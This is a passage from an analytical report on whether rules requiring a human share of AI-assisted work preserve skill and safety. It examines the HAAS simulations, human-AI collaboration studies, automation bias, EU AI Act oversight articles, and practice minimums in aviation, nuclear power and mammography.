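| Two tasks, four times each | 5.8 hours for those two, 10 for the other six |
| One task, eight times | 4.5 hours for that one, 10 for the other seven |

The most varied schedule leaves the developer fairly slow at everything. It makes sense if any of the eight systems could fail and a slow recovery would be acceptable. If losing the patient records would be much worse than any other failure, the developer should repeatedly practise recovering them, even if this is dull.

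Low monotony therefore isn't evidence that people are keeping their skills. A developer who approves designs, fault reports and database changes in constantly changing modes would have a low monotony score in HAAS but might be unable to do any of that work alone. A limit on monotony could still help keep reviewers alert and make the job bearable. But the manager should exempt practice from the limit, because otherwise a developer who restores the records by hand five times in a row would break it while doing what the team needs.

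## What do the constraints cost, and what do they preserve, in simulation?

In the HAAS simulations, stricter rules mostly replace work that the AI does alone with work that the AI leads and a person checks. They raise costs in software, can lower them slightly in manufacturing, and give people little extra practice. No run tests what people can still do without the AI, so the simulations can't show whether anyone stays skilled.

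### One person, one AI, eight cycles

Pelechano and colleagues simulate one person and one AI who share four tasks per cycle for eight cycles, or about two months if a cycle is a week. They run each setting 30 times with different random numbers and report the averages. In software, the person costs €50 an hour and the AI €2. In manufacturing, the person costs €32 an hour and the AI €8, which reflects the cost of running a collaborative robot.

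The same learning algorithm divides the work at all five levels of governance, from L0 (no rules) to L4 (the strictest). It has little time to learn, because it takes over only in the fourth cycle.

### What stricter rules cost

Quality and fatigue in this table run from 0 to 1.

| Level | Software: cost per feature | Quality | Fatigue | Manufacturing: cost per batch | Quality | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
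| L0 | €161 | 0.50 | 0.73 | €147 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| L1 | €162 | 0.50 | 0.74 | €145 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| L2 | €185 | 0.46 | 0.74 | €151 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| L3 | €199 | 0.44 | 0.76 | €139 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| L4 | €244 | 0.41 | 0.96 | €145 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

L1 changes almost nothing in software because its cap affects fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. From L2 onwards, each level costs more and produces worse work. The cost per feature is the cost of a cycle divided by its four tasks, so it ignores quality. Dividing it by quality roughly corrects for this, and raises the extra cost over L0 from 14 to 25 per cent for L2 and from 51 to 83 per cent for L4.

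In return, people's share of the software work rises from 23 per cent at L0 to 29 at L2, 34 at L3 and 41 at L4. Each extra percentage point adds about €3.80 to the cost of a feature between L0 and L2, and about €7 between L3 and L4. Only L4 reaches the clinics' 40 per cent minimum, but that minimum applies only to high-value tasks, and the paper gives no separate figure for those.

Manufacturing follows no such pattern. L3 is the cheapest level, 5 per cent below L0, and also the least tiring.

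Moderate rules do better when the algorithm has longer to learn. Over 16 cycles, L2 costs 1.5 per cent less than L0 in software and 4 per cent less in manufacturing. But L2's quality in software is also 4 per cent lower, so L0 is still slightly better value there. L4 remains the most expensive of the three levels tested over this period.

Pelechano and colleagues also compared the levels in eight scenarios, with ten runs each. L0 was cheapest in four: ordinary software work, software maintenance, a software deadline and the launch of a new manufactured product. L3 was cheapest in the other four: complex software, ordinary manufacturing, a quality crisis and a planned maintenance stop. They conclude that the best level depends on the work.

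Some of these differences may depend on the simulator's settings instead. The paper reports another set of ten runs for the same ordinary software and manufacturing scenarios, and the effect of moving from L0 to L2 is quite different:

| Change in cost from L0 to L2 | Main runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | +14% | +1% |
| Manufacturing | +3% | −11% |

Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. In the main software runs without rules, the middle half of the results for time per cycle fell between 23.10 and 23.17 hours, while the other runs averaged 25.07. The two sets probably used different settings, which the paper doesn't identify. In manufacturing, the simulations therefore don't even show whether moderate rules cost or save money.

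### Compared with what?

These percentages compare the rules with a learning algorithm that already leaves people a lot of work. Giving everything to the AI is the cheapest option in all eight simulated scenarios, at €39 per feature and €65 per batch, and the work is at least as good as the algorithm's at any level. L2 costs 4.8 times as much as AI-only work in software and 2.3 times as much in manufacturing.

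The unconstrained algorithm also seems to involve people partly by mistake. AI-only work had less regret (lost reward) in all 30 paired runs, in both domains. An algorithm that learned this would give people less to do, and the same rules would then appear to reduce reward more. Eventually it would reach the plan Banerjee and Singh describe in which people do only the required minimum.

The 14 per cent in software is therefore the penalty for adding rules to an arrangement that already includes people. A company ready to automate a job completely would have to compare L2 with the AI-only figure.

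### Supervision gained and practice gained

The most revealing results show how people and the AI divide tasks. The third column below gives the combined share of tasks that people do alone, lead with the AI's help, or split roughly equally with it, calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

| | AI alone | AI leads, person checks | Person does about half or more | Human share of all work |
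|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, L0 | 55.5% | 16.6% | 27.9% | 23.0% |
| Software, L2 | 22.7% | 54.4% | 22.8% | 29.1% |
| Software, L3 | 0% | 87.7% | 12.3% | 34.2% |
| Software, L4 | 0% | 70.1% | 29.9% | 40.6% |
| Manufacturing, L0 | 40.1% | 18.2% | 41.6% | 33.5% |
| Manufacturing, L2 | 14.7% | 52.9% | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Manufacturing, L3 | 3.1% | 83.2% | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Manufacturing, L4 | 3.1% | 80.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |

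In manufacturing, supervised work rises by 65 percentage points between L0 and L3, but the human share of all work rises by only half a point, so the rules add hardly any practice.

The constraints may even have reduced people's practice. Supervised work rose by 65 points but autonomous work fell by only 37, so the other 28 points replaced tasks on which people had been doing about half the work or more. At L3, HAAS requires supervised mode for quality inspection, predictive maintenance, and process programming and optimisation, so a worker who used to lead an inspection with the AI's help now approves the AI's inspection.

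This also explains why L3 is cheaper. Pelechano and colleagues call the effect workload buffering, because supervised work takes some of the load off a tired worker. L3 saves €32 per cycle compared with L0, the price of one hour of the worker's time. That is a good result for an organisation trying to reduce fatigue, but not for one trying to keep its workers in practice.

Even the 34 per cent human share at L3 may be too high. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates the overall share, and its formula for supervised work points to a lower one. For a task that needs as much judgement as analysing defects, the formula gives a rested worker 22 per cent of the work, and a worker at the average fatigue for L3 about 12 per cent. If every supervised task were like that, and people did all of every task in the third column, the human share would be only 32 per cent for rested workers and 24 per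 cent for workers at that fatigue.

In software, the human share of all work rises at every step after L1. But the extra work at L3 is checking, and the share of tasks on which people do about half or more of the work drops from 28 to 12 per cent. L4 raises that share to 30 per cent by giving requirements analysis and architecture design to people alone. It's the only level that clearly protects practice in particular software skills, but the worker's fatigue at that level is close to the maximum.

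How much practice people get from supervising depends on what they do while supervising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews experiments on people and finds that learning repeatedly depended on how much of the thinking they did themselves. In one, by Barcaui, 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. A developer who diagnoses a fault before reading the AI's answer may get useful practice in supervised mode, but HAAS would record the same share for someone who only reads the answer.

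### What passing a screen means

This table shows the share of Pelechano and colleagues' manufacturing runs that passed each of two screens. The acceptable screen covers basics such as quality and fatigue, and the responsible screen adds the capability-retention constraints. Each row uses a different reward for the learning algorithm.

| What the reward counts | L0: acceptable | L0: responsible | L2: acceptable | L2: responsible |
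|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, time, cost and well-being | 13% | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| Cost and time | 100% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Quality, cost and time | 3% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

L2 clearly beats L0 on the responsible screen, partly by construction. The screen limits the high-value work that the AI does alone and requires people to share in risky tasks. The L2 cap stops the AI from doing the riskier tasks alone, which directly produces some of what the screen measures.

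AI-only work fails in every run because even the acceptable screen requires some human participation. It would fail however good and cheap it was, so the result doesn't show that the standard is worth imposing.

At L2, the acceptable and responsible pass rates are identical under every reward. Because a run must pass the acceptable screen to pass the responsible one, equal rates mean that every L2 run that met the basic conditions also met the retention constraints. The 47 per cent that failed under the main reward failed a basic condition, most likely fatigue, which averaged 0.89. Tightening the retention constraints wouldn't have helped those runs, though adding a second worker might have.

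Without rules, all the runs are acceptable when the reward counts only cost and time, against 13 per cent when well-being has the largest weight. Average fatigue is also lower, at 0.85 instead of 0.93, probably because an algorithm rewarded only for saving time and money gives more of the work to the AI. So a large weight on well-being doesn't guarantee a less tired worker, and it didn't help the unconstrained runs pass the responsible screen.

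These results don't measure retained skill. The deskilling signal in HAAS is too weak to affect the results over eight cycles, and the paper describes each strategy's effect on skill mostly in terms of how much the person takes part. A more useful simulation would remove the AI after the last cycle and compare how well the person performed alone after working at L0, L2 and L4. Even then, the comparison would only show what follows from the rate of forgetting the programmers chose.

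### Assumptions about fatigue

HAAS uses a formula to generate the quality of each task from the task's five scores, such as creativity and ambiguity, plus random variation, which is larger for the person than for the AI. In software, a person who does everything alone scores 0.17 for quality, about a third of the AI's 0.51, and takes 42 hours to finish a cycle that takes the AI under 17.

Fatigue seems to account for much of that poor quality. It rises by 0.07 for each hour of work, before adjustments for complexity and task switching, so about 14 hours without rest would exhaust a fresh worker. The person who works alone stays at maximum fatigue on an ordinary 42-hour week. Few real developers are completely exhausted every week by a normal workload.

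When Pelechano and colleagues removed fatigue from the simulation at L2, quality rose from 0.46 to 0.51 in software and from 0.45 to 0.52 in manufacturing, both slightly better than AI-only work. The loss of quality under the rules may therefore come mostly from the assumption about fatigue.

It also comes from having one person do all the human work. The clinics have four developers, so the same total share would tire each of them much less. But HAAS gives shared work generous advantages in quality and time.

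Switching fatigue off slightly raised the cost of a cycle of software work, from €790 to €825, because the person still had to be paid.

### Assumptions about wages

At L2, the person's time makes up more than 90 per cent of the cost of software work. If the person and the AI cost the same per hour, costs would roughly follow the time taken, so L2 would cost about 4 per cent more than L0 instead of 14, and L4 about 16 per cent more instead of 51. Most of the extra cost in software therefore comes from the person costing more per hour than the AI.

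The paper's AI-only cost of €155 per cycle is harder to explain, because nearly 17 hours at €2 an hour should cost about €33. The difference would pay for about two and a half hours of human work, which AI-only runs aren't supposed to include. If the true cost is €33, human participation is even more expensive relative to AI-only work than the paper suggests.

An AI rate of €2 an hour is still plausible for average use. Futurism quotes documentation that puts the average cost of AI coding at about $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90 per cent of users. Over an eight-hour day, $13 is about $1.60 an hour.

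Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, because companies will use more AI and increasingly pay by the amount they use. But *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a coding benchmark has fallen. Both can be true if companies buy much more AI work as each piece gets cheaper. The falling price matters more for a rule about one particular task, and it makes human participation look more expensive by comparison.

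HAAS also counts the cost of people by the hour, as if the manager saved €50 whenever a developer worked an hour less. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams of developers and AI agents, counts full salaries regardless of how the developers spend their time. It bills most agents by the work they produce, up to the amount the developers can supervise.

The clinics are closer to this second arrangement. If a developer has a free afternoon, restoring a test database by hand adds nothing to the payroll. If the developer is busy, other work has to wait, and that work could be worth much more than €50 an hour. A manager should therefore estimate the cost of a minimum human share from the work it displaces, and schedule practice when that work matters least.

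### What better AI would change

The simulated AI scores about 0.5 for quality, which was probably too low for the best AI systems by the time the paper appeared. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested AI agents on 690 workplace tasks, such as sending emails. The best model completed 31.3 per cent of them in early 2023 and 97.7 per cent in mid-2026. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the simulation's quality score, which isn't a success rate.

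Pelechano and colleagues also replaced the simulated AI with real language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranking of strategies stayed the same, and quality fell by 0.05 to 0.06. The tests don't show how the constraints would perform with the strongest current systems, because they were preliminary and used models that were small or fast even when new.

A better AI would probably improve AI-only work more than shared work, since the person's contribution wouldn't improve with it. It would barely reduce the cost of shared work, which is nearly all wages. So the constraints would look worse on both quality and relative cost. The person's skill would be no less valuable in an outage, but the simulation doesn't count the ability to handle one.

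### Other tests of a minimum share

Some simulations do track unaided skill, but they provide less evidence about lost output. In *The enrichment paradox*, doing a fifth of tasks without AI left people with well under half of their original skill. The paper puts the loss from an AI-free day at about 20 per cent of that day's output, or 4 per cent of the week's if one day in five is AI-free, but it does not derive the daily figure. HAAS's assumptions lead to a larger loss. A person working alone in HAAS takes 42 hours to do software work that takes 24 hours at L2, so an AI-free day would lose about 43 per cent of its output, or 9 per cent of the week's.

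*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes another simulation, which comes closer to the missing test. Simulated people face random tasks, decide whether to rely on an AI, and sometimes have to manage without it. The paper uses the simulation to check whether its measures can distinguish healthy reliance on AI from reliance that erodes skill. It presents the simulation as a stylised testbed, not a realistic model of human thinking, so a manager can't use it to decide what minimum to set.

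Gan and Gan set a minimum level for people's ability to catch errors. This floor adds about 15 per cent to costs with their best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. It costs less than most of the human participation in HAAS because it allows training to replace production work and requires a level of skill instead of a share of the work.

No field trial appears to have randomly assigned some teams a minimum human share and compared their unaided skill with that of other teams. Some workplaces already require a minimum amount of practice, however. Gan and Gan note that US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they may use it. These rules show that organisations can enforce a minimum,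 but without a comparison group they can't show how much skill it preserves or whether a smaller one would be enough.

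## Does a human share in risky tasks make them safer?

The clinics' manager requires a developer and the AI to move the patient records together, assuming that the pair will make fewer serious mistakes than either would alone. Experiments suggest that this assumption is often false when the AI is the stronger of the two. A person can still make a risky task safer, but only under conditions that a rule about sharing the work doesn't guarantee.

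### Together or alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

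| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (may be due to chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

One group of researchers tested three tasks with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

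These results don't transfer directly to moving patient records. The experiments mostly measured average performance, while the manager is worried about rare, severe mistakes. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers knew afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while a manager has to choose beforehand. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to HAAS's supervised mode. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did better by 0.22, but with so few experiments the difference could be due to chance.

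Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with the earlier ones, so this doesn't show that collaboration has got worse. Combinations did better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, which favours sharing the work over having people approve it at the end. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

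Participants in most of the older experiments also had little chance to get better at working with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Tentative evidence suggests that studies that gave this feedback had better results. The clinics' manager could give developers similar feedback by telling them which of the changes they approved later caused faults.

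### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Some of the most direct tests come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

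Doctors with a stronger AI still scored below leading AI models working alone in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 101 general doctors wrote plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. They did better with AI than with conventional resources. Those who used the chatbot exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case, on average, and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans.

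Yet if the doctors had added everything the assistant, GPT-5.4, recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's answers. The doctors and the AI had made different mistakes, but the doctors didn't take full advantage of this.

Nobody knows exactly why. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested whether doctors were telling the chatbot too little. Using chat logs from two trials, it compared doctors who pasted in the whole case with those who pasted parts, wrote a summary or typed short queries. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

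Seeing an AI's answer can also lead doctors to abandon their own correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

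Better scores on written cases may not lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which only some clinical officers had AI assistance. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistance appeared safe, but any benefit was probably modest. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it can't show whether the officers made the AI safer.

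### How a reviewer can make a good AI worse

A simple calculation helps explain why people add less as the AI improves. Let *a* be the fraction of the AI's outputs that are correct, *c* the fraction of its errors that a reviewer finds and fixes, and *f* the fraction of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer changes the fraction of correct outputs by:

(1 − a)c − af

Suppose a developer fixes 60 per cent of the AI's errors and spoils 2 per cent of its correct work.

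| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the developer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 97.6% |

The developer is equally skilled and careful in every row. But when the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the developer has few errors to fix and many chances to spoil correct work.

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but with the patient records they aren't. Rejecting a sound step might delay the clinics by an hour, while missing a faulty one could corrupt thousands of records. Even with the 99 per cent AI, the developer is worth having if a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as spoiling a correct step. The manager can reduce the risk further by letting the developer stop the AI and ask for another check, but not rewrite its work alone, so that an unnecessary intervention only causes a delay.

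### Complacency and automation bias

The calculation also assumes that the developer stays equally careful, which is unlikely. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should, and automation bias means giving its output too much weight relative to other evidence. A 2010 review of research on both, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it.

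Both problems tend to grow as the AI becomes more reliable. A developer who reads carefully will often find a fault if one change in twenty is faulty, but if only one in a thousand is, weeks of careful reading may turn up nothing, and other work starts to look more useful. Wu and colleagues add that people come to trust accurate systems, and that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

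*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have become complacent or learned that the AI was usually right, and agreement rates can't distinguish the two. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change. That is somewhat reassuring, though mortality is too crude a measure to reveal most missed clots.

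Less careful review doesn't always mean more errors overall. Suppose 5 per cent of the AI's changes are faulty and a developer misses a fifth of those. Then 1 per cent of all changes are released with a fault.

- If a better AI gets only 0.5 per cent of changes wrong, the clinics are safer even if the developer stops reading altogether.
- If the AI improves only to 2 per cent and the developer starts to miss 60 per cent of the faults, 1.2 per cent of changes go out with a fault, which is worse than before.

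The danger is therefore greatest when the AI improves enough to make people relax but not enough to make up for the faults they then miss. Even when it does improve enough, the manager may be counting on a safeguard that no longer exists. If the manager still believes that the developer catches four faults in five, they will expect one faulty release in a thousand and get up to five.

It is unclear whether explanations from the AI help. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review research across several fields in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* and warn that detailed explanations can overwhelm people and make them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more with AI that explained itself, but this finding was also exploratory.

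### When a person makes the task safer

A person is most useful when they know something the AI doesn't. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent after seeing AI advice, but one rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. A developer might likewise know that one clinic enters birth dates in an unusual format, which the AI can't tell from the documentation. This advantage disappears if someone writes the exception down for the AI, or if the developer loses touch with the clinics.

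The person and the AI also need to make different mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of database moves. If the developer misses 20 per cent of these mistakes, 1 per cent of moves go wrong. If both rely on the same outdated manual, the developer might miss 80 per cent, and 4 per cent of moves would go wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about research, where people and AI may share errors because they draw on the same literature, data and assumptions.

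Combining separate human and AI judgements can improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled out. A developer who just reads and approves the AI's plan loses some of this benefit, so the manager could have the developer list what might go wrong before seeing the plan.

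But a second AI can also provide a different view. Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's medical advice, and teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's model reviewing its own work. The gains depended on a strong model being the final reviewer. If another AI would catch most of the mistakes the developer would catch, the safety argument for including the developer is weaker.

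Finally, the person needs enough time and authority to act. If the AI moves all the records in four minutes and the developer reviews the result the next morning, the developer can only report the damage. Ahmed and colleagues warn that unclear roles leave people unsure who may decide what. The manager could keep the old database running, have the AI move the records in batches, and let the developer stop the move without asking anyone.

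A developer could meet the manager's rule by doing a tenth of the work and still know nothing the AI doesn't, share its blind spots and have no power to stop it. For safety, the rule should specify what the developer checks, when, and what they may do about a problem, even if that reduces their share of the work.

### Does shared work preserve skill?

Sharing a risky task with AI may still leave people less able to do it alone. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) appear to support this worry in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. They collected 8,356 scenarios of how AI agents could cause harm at work and classed 21.3 per cent of them as capability erosion. Of those, 97 per cent involved augmentation, where an agent helps a worker, and 3 per cent involved automation.

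La Malfa and colleagues generated these risks with a small language model, gpt-4o-mini, rather than observing them in a workplace. They gave it descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and prompted it to list up to five possible risks per task. They also had it label how severe each risk was and whether it came from augmentation or automation. They told it to consider how people interact with agents, which makes over-reliance an obvious risk to list.

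The 97 per cent figure also follows largely from the study's definitions. The study defines automation as replacing the human task completely, so a typical automation scenario has no worker left in the task whose skill could fade. The model therefore described lost jobs in these scenarios rather than capability erosion. A fair comparison would follow people who had either shared a task with AI or handed it over completely, and then test them without AI. Full automation can erode skill too, as it did for the accountants.

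La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers in ten jobs to rate the plausibility of ten scenarios each, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5. But workers in the same job rated the same ten, so they assessed at most 100 different scenarios. A plausible scenario may still be rare, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as estimates of how often these risks occur in real workplaces.

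The study therefore supports only the modest conclusion that keeping a worker involved doesn't automatically protect their skill. About 80 per cent of its capability-erosion scenarios concern people who stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. That fits the experiments, in which what people learned depended on how much of the thinking they did. It also fits the colonoscopy results, if the Polish doctors' lower detection rates reflect any loss of skill.

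Dividing a task by who does each part better can also weaken the developer's skills, because the developer never practises the parts the AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates don't cover long-term effects such as skill retention, so the experiments in the meta-analyses can't show how large this loss is.

### Who pays for practice on live work?

If the AI would do a risky task more safely alone, requiring a person to share it for practice puts other people at greater risk. A patient whose records are corrupted gains nothing from the developer's experience and never agreed to be put at risk for it. The objection is even stronger in surgery, where a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

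One reply is that the people put at risk by live practice benefit from it later. Suppose practice causes one extra serious fault every ten years, and an outage that calls for the skill happens once every twenty years. During that outage, a team without the skill would cause four extra faults. Over twenty years, practice causes two faults and prevents four. The clinics' patients face both risks, so they could reasonably accept the practice. Someone having a single operation has less reason to accept it, since they take the risk now and may never need a surgeon again.

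Doctors have also always trained on patients, and today's patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier ones. But this was easier to defend when patients needed a doctor anyway and a supervised trainee could provide adequate care. If an AI alone would be clearly safer, the patient gives up better care so that a doctor can train, which requires a stronger justification.

Wu and colleagues argue that the potential harm from AI advice should be compared with the harm from the alternatives. In 37 per cent of their cases, doing nothing could have caused severe harm, a higher rate than for following any of the AI models they evaluated. The same comparison is a reason not to make doctors work without AI on live cases, because the doctors in the trial wrote better plans with its help. It favours live practice without AI only if the alternative is having nobody able to treat patients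 when the AI fails.

The best reply to this objection is to avoid the conflict between practice and safety. A developer can practice by restoring a test copy of the records, or by working out a solution and having the AI check it before anything reaches the clinics. People in other jobs can use simulators. If such practice is good enough, the objection holds, and the manager shouldn't use patients' live records for training. If people can learn some part of the skill only on live work, the manager should choose cases where mistakes can be reversed and have someone ready to step in. People should have to share the riskiest tasks only if their involvement makes those tasks safer.

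### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not directly require employers to maintain their workers' skills. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

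Awareness of automation bias may not help much, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't reliably prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. This makes independent errors more likely to be caught, but it doesn't give people practice at doing the task themselves.

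Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If those people lost that competence, the deployer would arguably have to act, but it could replace them instead of retraining them. A person may also be competent to oversee a system without being able to do its work. Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice, as US rules do for reactor operators, or requires overseers to be tested without AI.

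The Act's rule on AI literacy doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns people's ability to deal with AI, not their ability to do a job without it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, weakened the rule by replacing a duty to ensure staff's AI literacy with a duty to support its development. Employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

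The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they delayed the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, and the examples come from the National Law Review.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | AI used in employment, education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
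| AI built into regulated products | Medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The amended Act allows limits on the oversight duties in Article 14 for some regulated products, where other EU product law gives at least equivalent protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

An AI that writes code for a booking system probably falls into neither high-risk category. The clinics' manager would then have no duty under these articles to keep a developer involved in moving the patient records or to maintain that developer's skills.

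## How can practice be arranged so that skill survives?

For decades, regulators in aviation, nuclear power and breast screening have set minimum amounts of practice. They require a certain amount of a particular activity over a set period, rather than a share of the work, and specify what people must do to return after falling below the minimum. The manager of the clinics' team could copy this approach, but there is often little evidence for the specific numbers.

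### Practice floors in three professions

The rules for pilots and reactor operators come from the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, under *Pilot qualification* and *Conditions of licenses*. The mammography rule comes from regulations under the US Mammography Quality Standards Act.

| | Minimum | Period | Does practice off the job count? | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
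| Airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft | 90 days | Yes, in an approved simulator | Three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure |
| Power-reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Calendar quarter | No | 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator |
| Doctors who read mammograms | 960 examinations | 24 months | Reading examinations that another doctor also reads counts | Up to 240 examinations under supervision |

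The reactor rule requires far more time than the pilots' rule. Seven 8-hour shifts are about 11 per cent of a full-time quarter, while three landings take minutes. The eCFR definition counts only time in a shift-crew position that requires a licence, so simulator hours don't qualify. The rule mainly keeps operators familiar with their own plant. Someone returning after a lapse must tour the whole plant and join the shift handovers.

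Operators get little practice with emergencies on quiet shifts, so they need to practice them on simulators. The US nuclear regulator revised its licensing rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and explained in the Federal Register (1987) that operators must be able to handle malfunctions as well as normal operation. It didn't want anyone to cause malfunctions in a real reactor for a test. It also required regular checks that each simulator behaves like the plant, because an inaccurate one could teach operators the wrong response.

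Airline pilots can meet their recency minimum entirely in a simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as routine for relief pilots on international flights, and many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic. But according to the training rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, time in even the most advanced simulators doesn't count towards a new pilot's required experience on actual flights, or replace the check of a pilot's performance on a normal route.

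The wording of a minimum also determines what people practise. The general US rule for pilots in command, in eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, counts a landing only if the pilot was the only person handling the controls. The airline rule requires only that the pilot "made" the landing. The mammography rule counts an examination even if software has already marked the suspicious spots, so a doctor could meet it every year without reading any image unaided. If the clinics' manager requires each developer to "restore the records" once a quarter, the rule should specify whether the AI may help.

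### What supports the numbers

Britain's breast screening programme expects each reader to read 5,000 cases a year, more than ten times the US minimum. The two countries organise screening differently, but a gap that large suggests that research hasn't settled how many cases a doctor needs to read to stay skilled.

Pilots' rules have a somewhat better basis. Casner and colleagues trace them partly to a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect this difference. They let a private pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allow a gap of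 only six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking.

There is evidence for setting different intervals for different skills, but it doesn't establish the right interval for each. The pilots in the 1971 study had already lost cognitive skill after four months, so a six-month limit may be too long.

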